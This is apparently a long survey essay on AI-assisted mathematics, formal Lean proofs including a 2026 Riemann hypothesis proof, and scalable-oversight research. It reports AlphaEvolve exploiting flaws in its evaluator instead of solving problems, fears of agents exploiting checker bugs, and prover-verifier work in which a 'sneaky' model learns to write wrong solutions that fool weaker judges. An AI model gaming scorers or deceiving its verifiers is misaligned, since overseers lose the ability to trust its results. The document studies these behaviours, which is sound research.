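Computing is often the cheapest part. Davies and colleagues trained each model for their knot and Kazhdan–Lusztig projects within several hours on a machine with one graphics processor, not counting the time spent generating data. On one of the 67 problems, an inequality about functions, AlphaEvolve beat the best published bound for a few dollars in language model fees. The cheap model used there needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it cost roughly 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

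The work of Davies and colleagues required mostly expert time, because no attribution score could supply concepts such as the natural slope or the hypercube decomposition. AlphaEvolve reduces the preparation to a few hours per problem on average, but Georgiev and colleagues found that it always performed much better when an expert on the problem wrote its instructions. Someone also has to write an evaluator without loopholes, because the system sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

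The time needed for a proof varies widely. Murmurations of modular forms took about a year to prove, while combinatorial invariance took almost five years from the candidate formula to the proof. No one could have predicted either delay from a model's accuracy.

To get a proof, mathematicians often accept a narrower result. The knot theorem gives only a weak bound for heavily twisted knots, and the proof of the hypercube formula covers only one decomposition of each interval. The formula for Kakeya sets covers only roughly half of the odd primes and gives only an upper bound on the smallest possible size.

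### Cheaper proofs in 2026

AI systems have sharply reduced the effort some proofs take. Ferudun used OpenAI's GPT Pro and Codex to explore arguments, search the literature, run calculations and write the Lean proofs for conjecture 141 and the two after it. *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026), whose author also used Codex, refuted another conjecture from the same list with an infinite family of graphs. FirstPrinciples' *AI system 'Theo Conjecture' solves 35-year-old math conjecture* (2026) describes a proof of a 1989 prediction about primes by Paul Erdős and William Staton. The prediction grew out of a question from Graffiti. The system also found an unpredicted second term in the formula.

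In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also proved a conjecture that people had worked on for longer, the *cycle double cover conjecture*, which is more than 50 years old. It states that if a graph stays connected when any single edge is removed, some collection of cycles covers every edge exactly twice. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noga Alon as saying that "surprisingly, the proof is short."

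People without mathematical training can now obtain proofs, though the process can be slow and expensive. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes a Lean proof that took a month of free time and a large number of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. John Conway's 50-year-old conjecture is about omnific integers, a number system that includes infinitely large whole numbers. The conjecture states that whenever ab = cd, the four numbers can be split into shared factors, as 4 × 15 = 6 × 10 can be written as (2 × 2) × (3 × 5) = (2 × 3) × (2 × 5).

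These are all published successes, so they have the same bias as the famous cases. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists many more, including ten results from OpenAI's Astra model, but a list of solved problems omits the failed attempts. When attempts are counted, success rates are much lower. One AI agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. If that is the price of an attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $12,000 at $300 per attempt.

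Whether a conjecture gets proved also depends on the system used. Hu and colleagues first gave the 330 conjectures to three openly available models trained to write Lean proofs, then used agents with tools and human guidance. Lean accepted none of the three models' proofs. Some relied on missing or renamed parts of Lean's library, and others left steps unproved or took forbidden shortcuts.

*AutoGraphForge* (2026) describes a similar system whose proving stage has so far passed only a basic test. The system proved that a graph's smallest degree is at most its largest, and that a set of mutually connected vertices cannot contain more vertices than the whole graph. It may not yet be able to prove harder conjectures, partly because they use invariants that were not in the prover's training data. Machine-made conjectures often combine unusual quantities, so someone may have to define those quantities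 in Lean and prove their basic properties before a prover can make progress.

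## When a machine writes the proof: formal checking and human understanding

A wrong definition can do more harm than a missing one, which only delays a proof. Lean checks a proof against the statement in the file, using whatever definitions the file contains, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches what its author meant.

### How a proof assistant works

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. This definition adapts an example from the home page of Lean:

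```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ d ∣ n
```

In words, a natural number n is prime if it is greater than 1 and no d strictly between 1 and n divides it. The example then states that every number above 1 has a prime factor:

```
theorem has_prime_factor : ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

The proof has two cases. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. Otherwise some d between 1 and n divides it, and applying the theorem to d gives a prime that divides d and therefore n. For n = 12 we might take d = 6 and then 3, which is prime. Lean lets the theorem appear in its own proof because d is smaller than n, so the recursion must end.

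Authors rarely write out every step. They use commands that search for the routine ones, and Lean turns the result into a long list of elementary steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each one. A faulty search command can waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is faulty too.

Because trusting one program is risky, users also run important proofs through checkers written by other people. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this became urgent in 2026, when AI models helped uncover a burst of bugs in the kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. He wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

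### A proved statement that means something else

Suppose the definition of a prime omits `1 < n`. The number 1 then counts as prime, because no whole number lies strictly between 1 and 1. The theorem can now be proved in one line by taking p = 1, which divides every whole number. Every checker would correctly accept this proof, but the result has nothing to do with primes.

Lean ignores the comments in a file, so readers can't rely on them to describe the code correctly. On Lean's home page, the comment above a correct piece of code describes a prime as having "no trivial divisors", but every number n has the trivial divisors 1 and n.

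Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a different kind of error in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Since nobody can prove a false statement, this mistake is less dangerous than one that makes the statement too easy, which can go unnoticed.

Buzzard asks four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Programs can answer the last three, but somebody has to read the two statements to answer the first.

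The reading is short if the statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts have vetted. Otherwise it can be very long. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. An error in the definition of one of those groups would probably have made the classification false, and so impossible to prove.

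### Problems in the October release

OpenAI's October release, which included the proof of combinatorial invariance, still left a lot to read. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, *Transformation*, counted 377 claimed proofs in 722 papers. Within three days, OpenAI had withdrawn three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a misplaced minus sign.

About 42% of the papers did have Lean code, but people who read it found technical errors in a handful of the formal statements, all easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, said that some formalizations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers, or only parts of them, though he had not confirmed this himself. By November, Buzzard could report that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity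 conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

Other complaints were about the writing. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague for anyone to verify, so he could not point to a specific flaw in them. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in a paper on a three-dimensional tile, but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read".

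A correct Lean proof may also fail to support the paper that comes with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but Lean did not check the written argument, which could therefore contain an error.

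### From a finite check to a general claim

A statement can also match its author's intent exactly and still cover less than the claim people draw from it. Lean could verify Mertens's inequality for every x from 2 to 10,000, even though the general conjecture is false.

Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, argue that AI research agents too easily confuse finite certificates with general theorems. Their agent, EPOCH, records what the evidence for each result covers. For mathematics, the record separates finite computations, general arguments and formal proofs, and notes any "missing bridge" between them. Each check returns supported, refuted or unresolved, and EPOCH keeps a result only if every check supports it.

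What a finite check proves depends on the claim. EPOCH found a procedure that selects the median of 23 numbers with at most 54 comparisons, and checking it proves nothing about 25 numbers. But EPOCH also found a nine-element counterexample to a proposed ordering of certain coefficients, and a Lean check of that one case is enough to refute the general claim. Showing that the ordering fails infinitely often takes a further argument, and Guo and colleagues report an infinite family of counterexamples. Their benchmarks score the quality of the agent's solutions, not how often the records prevent the agent from claiming too much.

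### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

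Checking the statement was easy because Mathlib already contained a version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the rest in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland, whose plots had linked murmurations to p/N, ran many of these checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and that one independent checker finished in less than 28 minutes.

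Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI, went online the same day. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two functions of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices both have a huge number of terms, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes polynomially many additions and multiplications. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has none. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least

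$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations for some constant c > 0 and all large n. A polynomial bound $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$ (with logarithms to base 2), and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial is enough.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI followed within four hours with its own proof and 440,000 lines of Lean, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The same article notes that the permanent is easy to compute in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant. A formal statement that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false,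 and the proof needs a different polynomial for that case.

Experts admitted they had absorbed little of this. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that "from what little I understand so far," both proofs of VP ≠ VNP use some kind of compression and then diagonalization, a classic way to construct something that differs from every item on a list. Sutherland said that there was "much work to be done to understand the mathematical details" of the Riemann proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations came first, followed by a Navier–Stokes proof whose strategy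 was clear but whose paper still needed work, and then the Riemann proof.

### Truth, meaning and explanation

Working through a good human proof usually gave a mathematician certainty that the statement was true, confidence that it was the intended statement, and an explanation to reuse elsewhere. Mathematicians can now get some of these without the others. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean supplied certainty and Mathlib's vetted definition supplied confidence in the statement, but the explanation is still mostly missing.

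Even before AI, a person could check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

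Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, comes closest to the view that certainty is enough. He writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. Aaronson regards a Lean proof as stronger certification than journals normally demand, and has lost patience with people who reject such proofs because AI wrote them. But he expects that 17 million lines of code will not satisfy mathematicians, and that extracting the ideas will take years.

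Others think a checked theorem is unfinished work. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, suggested treating OpenAI's October papers as something like "raw data". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, is redesigning it to highlight why results are true. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

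Which side is right depends on what someone wants from the theorem. A paper that assumes the Riemann hypothesis relies only on the hypothesis being true, so its results now hold unconditionally even if its author never opens the Lean files. But someone who hopes to extend the proof of VP ≠ VNP to P ≠ NP has to know why that proof works.

### What formalization costs now

Formal proofs used to take years of expert labor. The Kepler conjecture, which people formalized in older proof assistants, shows how much has changed:

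| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Lines at first | After shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People, in about 20 work-years | 500,000 | – |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | AI, Math Inc. | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI, Anthropic, in 11 days | 13 million | – |
| Riemann hypothesis | AI, with Alpöge | 17 million | 76,000 |
| VP ≠ VNP | AI, Anthropic | 73,000 | – |
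| VP ≠ VNP | AI, OpenAI | 440,000 | – |

Ordinary papers have become cheap to formalize for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. In early 2026, he and a collaborator got two joint papers into Lean within a month. He also uses Lean during research. A paper of more than 100 pages may have five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and checking each part as he finishes it lets him take more risks with the next.

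Running the checks can still require unusual hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile them. He succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Turning formal proofs into readable ones

Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also made a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The theorem statements are unchanged, and six kernels accepted the compact edition.

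Others are writing explanations. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, outlines the proof and links each step to the Lean code. The hard part uses number theory to put an upper bound on certain sums over primes. A zero with real part above ½ would contradict that bound, and because the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½, there can be none on the other side either. The atlas team also had Lean separately check the deduction from the bound to the hypothesis, with the bound as an assumption, so readers can study that deduction without first mastering the rest of the proof.

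AI can also help explain proofs in ordinary prose. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation algorithms, and he thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch predicts in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that people will produce enlightening accounts of these results, but that it will take time. Taylor uses automatic formalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct, but warns that people lose some understanding this way. He thinks they gain perhaps the deepest understanding when they lead the formalization themselves and have to find the best way to state and prove each result.

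The most detailed guide to the Riemann proof is still incomplete. Rubinstein (2026) wrote the 265-page draft *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* with three AI systems to explain the argument in the style of classical number theory. The draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms. The Lean code proves the inequality, but the draft does not yet give a readable proof of any of the hypotheses.

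## Human proof as a model for overseeing claims beyond human ability

Mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 because small, trusted programs checked every step, though few can yet explain why the hypothesis is true. AI safety researchers would like a similar way to check claims outside mathematics. An AI system might recommend a drug or a change to a power grid for reasons that the people responsible cannot follow. Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how an overseer with limited abilities and resources can still evaluate such a system (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

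One proposal copies the practice of mathematicians. People would not trust the system's judgment, however good its record. They would act on a claim only after someone had produced a reconstruction that weaker judges, human or machine, could check for themselves. This works if four things are true:

1. The judgment has a reconstruction.
2. Someone can find it at a reasonable cost.
3. Checking it is easier than finding it.
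4. It covers the cases in which people want to rely on the judgment.

### Testing the premises

Some judgments may have no reconstruction short enough for a person to read. Protein structure predictors are the clearest candidate so far, and chess networks may be another. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength.

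However, a reconstruction does not have to describe how the system reached its judgment. The proof of the knot theorem doesn't mention the network that suggested it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *explainability*, an account of the model's own reasoning, from *legibility*, which lets a reader verify that an answer is correct. Legibility is enough for checking whether one claim is true, but predicting what the system will do next requires an account of the system itself.

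Finding a reconstruction can take years, as it did for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, and many attempts fail. People can delegate the search to an AI system they don't trust, as long as the proof is checked independently of that system, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it.

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It takes a while to find the factors of 8,051 by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, accepts that a student can oversee AI in such cases. When there is no easy check, the student needs much of the skill the AI was supposed to replace. A student who can recite the definition of a limit but can't use it may also be unable to tell whether an AI-written argument uses it correctly. Such students may not notice the problem either, because the least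 competent people are the worst at judging their own understanding.

Help from another model may not close the gap. In one study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a language model advised people on how to research unfamiliar questions, and experts judged much of the advice unhelpful.

Incomplete coverage is the hardest failure to notice. The readable criterion for Kronecker coefficients, for example, left most of the triples for n = 20 undecided. Someone who needs an answer for one of these triples can only trust the classifier or go without. People tend to consult a powerful system about unusual cases, which a short rule is most likely to leave out.

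### Microscope AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared ways to get useful work from advanced AI safely. One proposal, *microscope AI*, uses a model as a source of knowledge and never lets it act. As Beth Barnes paraphrases it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, researchers train a model, use interpretability tools to examine what it has learned, and then use those insights to do the task themselves.

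Barnes says this could be safer because nobody deploys anything that resembles an agent, and because people can inspect each piece of knowledge before they use it. Inspection gives them a chance to notice if the model has learned a concept that will fail on new cases.

The work on knots was a small example of this, because people can use the theorem without the network. The network that learned to predict orbits is a better example, because the formula extracted from it predicted orbits more accurately than the network did.

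The main objection is that people may extract only part of what the model has learned. On knots, the best small network was a few points more accurate than the natural slope, a difference with no practical consequences. But if a company loses that much accuracy by replacing a trading or medical model with readable rules, a competitor that lets its model act directly will have an advantage. Hubinger therefore evaluates proposals on competitiveness as well as safety.

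### Imitative generalization

People could search for readable knowledge from the start, instead of training a model and then trying to read it. This is the idea behind *imitative generalization*, which Barnes developed with Paul Christiano from Christiano's earlier proposal. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thinks neural networks go wrong because they have the "wrong universal prior". A *prior* is a judgment of how plausible each hypothesis is before anyone looks at the data.

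Barnes explains a simplified version with photos of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some in the new, unlabelled photos stand on grass. A network might learn to label any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky. That rule works on the labelled photos, but a person would find it absurd.

The method searches for a text z, a set of instructions for labelling photos, that maximizes

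$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)}\log P_H(y\mid x,z).$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions z, and $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that people who follow them would give photo x its correct label y. The sum runs over the labelled photos. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and a model trained to imitate them labels the rest. Since people cannot score millions of candidate instructions, other models learn to imitate their scores from comparisons between pairs of candidates.

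Suppose that people give the instruction "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a prior of one in a thousand, and the snow rule one in a million. Each explanation's score is the natural log of its prior plus the log probability it gives the labels. With 100 photos and a probability of 0.9 for each correct label, the husky description scores −6.9 − 10.5 = −17.4. The snow rule fits slightly better if it gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, but its score is still lower, at −13.8 − 5.1 = −18.9. With 200 such photos, the snow rule would score higher, at −24.1 against −28.0. Human judgment can decide between explanations that fit about equally well, but enough misleading data will outweigh it.

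In imitative generalization, people make the predictions from the text itself, so if the text omits something important, their predictions are worse and the text gets a lower score. By contrast, when a model is asked to explain its answers afterwards, the explanation might have nothing to do with how the model arrived at them.

Barnes's main worry is that some knowledge may not fit into words. People recognize dog breeds partly by unconscious pattern matching, and a text containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long. She finds it even less clear how instructions could help someone with protein folding.

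Barnes suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person could hardly label a photo from instructions about pixels, but could do it if told that the parts of a network annotated "floppy ears" or "fluffy coat" were active. The notes could be wrong. If someone labels the snow detector "husky detector", the labelled photos will not expose the mistake. People would have to notice that this part of the network responds to snow and ignores ears and fur. Barnes calls imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Both it and microscope AI depend on whether an understandable version of the model's knowledge exists, which is still an open question.

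### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test that question because machines play far better than people, and a strong player can at least try to learn from them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who have all held world championship titles.

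They represented a concept as a list of weights v on the activations in one layer of the network. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations of a game. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared its preferred continuation with a weaker one and required

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step t, where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations along the better and the weaker line. Among the lists that satisfied these conditions, they looked for one with few non-zero weights. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that a good plan avoids.

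They then kept only the concepts that passed two tests, fewer than 2% of those they had found. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether the student improved on other such positions. Their criteria for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second test removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

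Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A correct answer was one that matched AlphaZero's choice:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
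| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The sample is tiny, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. A strong player can check that this sacrifice works and that it would lose without the pawn move.

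But it is a reason for one move, and the method does not produce a written description of any concept. Schut and colleagues offer their own descriptions and warn that these may not capture the concepts fully. The grandmasters learned from examples, which shows that people can acquire some of a machine's skill. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that human Go players have also improved since AlphaGo. But acquiring the skill does not give an overseer a statement to check.

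### Explanations that fail on similar positions

Language models can supply the missing statements, but these are often wrong. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) asked eight models why the chess program Stockfish rates one move above another. Each model was given four positions that followed from the better move and four that followed from a worse one, and wrote its reasons as short programs that return true or false for any position.

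Press and Golubev tested each reason on 24 new positions. Eight came after the better move, eight after the worse one, and eight after the better move followed by a mistake that lost the player the advantage. A reason's score was its lowest accuracy on the three groups. The reason "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true after the mistake, so it had nothing to do with the advantage.

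When asked directly, the models averaged between 0.031 and 0.173. Press and Golubev then had them propose general chess ideas one at a time, kept those more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and chose explanations from this list. Scores rose to between 0.174 and 0.296. The scoring is strict, since one bad group is enough to ruin a reason's score, but a program that answered true or false at random would still average about 0.35, so none of these explanations could serve as a reliable check on Stockfish.

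People were not much better at telling good explanations from bad. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one in 61% of 232 choices, though the margin of error just includes 50%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time. When all the players agreed on a pair, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 78% of the time.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

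Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models to make their answers easier to check. They set up a game between a strong model, the *prover*, and a much weaker one, the *verifier*. The prover writes solutions to grade-school math problems in one of two roles. The helpful role earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that convince it. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on the latest solutions, so that tricks that fooled the previous verifier stop working.

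The aim is to achieve two properties from the theory of proof systems, though real models only approximate them. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that tries to deceive it.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, to see whether people benefited too. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of the less optimized model. Training with the game kept solutions as easy to judge as before, but accuracy improved only half as much as it did when the model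 was trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*.

The sneaky solutions improved as well. One problem states that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one did its arithmetic correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave an answer of 75. Contractors caught fewer of the later errors, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

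The difference in ability between prover and verifier also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to judge. Poor settings may have caused this, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak for any solution to help them.

They also suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Their solver was correct on 57.0% of test problems, and the rewritten solutions were correct on 56.9%. A single model trained in the older way reached 22.3%. Mathematicians divided the work with the knot network in roughly the same way, since the network only had to predict and people did the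 explaining. Rewriting barely changed accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether it made the solutions easier for people to check.

### How oversight differs from mathematics

Mathematics has a final check, the proof assistant, that most other fields lack. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) points out that in empirical work, a calculation and its test can agree because both contain the same mistake. If a table lists patients' weights in pounds but labels them as kilograms, a program that calculates doses from it will pass a test that uses the same table. Weighing one patient would expose the error, but only if somebody thinks to do it.

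*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that an overseer may verify a true claim and still come away with a misleading interpretation that the system chose. For example, a treatment that raises survival from 1% to 2% doubles the survival rate, but 98% of patients still die. Someone who hears only that the treatment doubles survival may make a bad decision based on a verified fact.

The networks in the mathematical cases were not trained to persuade anyone, and the false patterns that the knot network suggested to Lackenby were accidents. A system trained on human approval may instead learn to produce whatever convinces people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges who heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, were less accurate than judges who heard two advisers argue for opposite answers. When the single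 adviser was human, many of the errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

This is a particular problem for methods in which the model teaches people. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to work out what a person already knows and explain superhuman concepts step by step. They concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may be unsuitable for a deceptive one.

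Researchers also chose questions they had some hope of answering. Schut and colleagues kept the concepts that another program could learn, and Kirchner and colleagues used school problems with known answers. Overseers cannot choose this way because they have to deal with whatever the system recommends.

Finally, mathematicians can wait for a proof. Nobody was harmed while the conjecture about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials remained open, but a doctor may have to choose a treatment today. AI has shortened the wait for many proofs to days or hours, but it cannot do the same for a claim about what a drug does to people over ten years.

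### Partial checks and refusals

Supporters of the proposal can reply that a partial check can still be useful. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a reader checks ten at random. If ten steps are wrong, the reader will find at least one error about 67% of the time. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching careless work than a single well-placed flaw. During training, the sneaky prover moved toward flaws that are harder to catch this way. Most parts of its solutions became sounder, but at least one part remained clearly wrong.

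*Debate* can make up for this by adding an opponent, a second AI system that points out the weakest step, so the judge only has to examine that one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes protocols of this general kind, in which a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim. They require an argument that can be broken into steps a person can judge alone, and an opponent that can find the flaw.

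Overseers can also look inside an AI system, which they cannot do with a human adviser. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that requiring government experts to document their reasons holds them to account for what they say they did, which may differ from what they did. If interpretability tools become good enough, officials could compare a model's stated reasons with its actual computation. Kim and colleagues have suggested, so far only as a proposal, questioning a model while researchers alter its internal parts, because a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it did not choose.

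The strictest policy is to reject any claim that nobody can reconstruct. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. People can reconstruct 300 of them, and 297 of those are right. If people act only on those 300, they make 3 mistakes instead of 100, but they also give up 603 good recommendations. This is sensible if a mistake could be catastrophic and doing nothing is safe.

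People who reject an AI system's advice often still have to act. A hospital, for example, still has to treat the patient, so it relies on a doctor's judgment, much of which has no reconstruction either. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can hardly explain. Society relies on such judgments when it can compare them with outcomes, and people can test an AI system the same way when outcomes arrive soon enough and mistakes are not too harmful to learn from.
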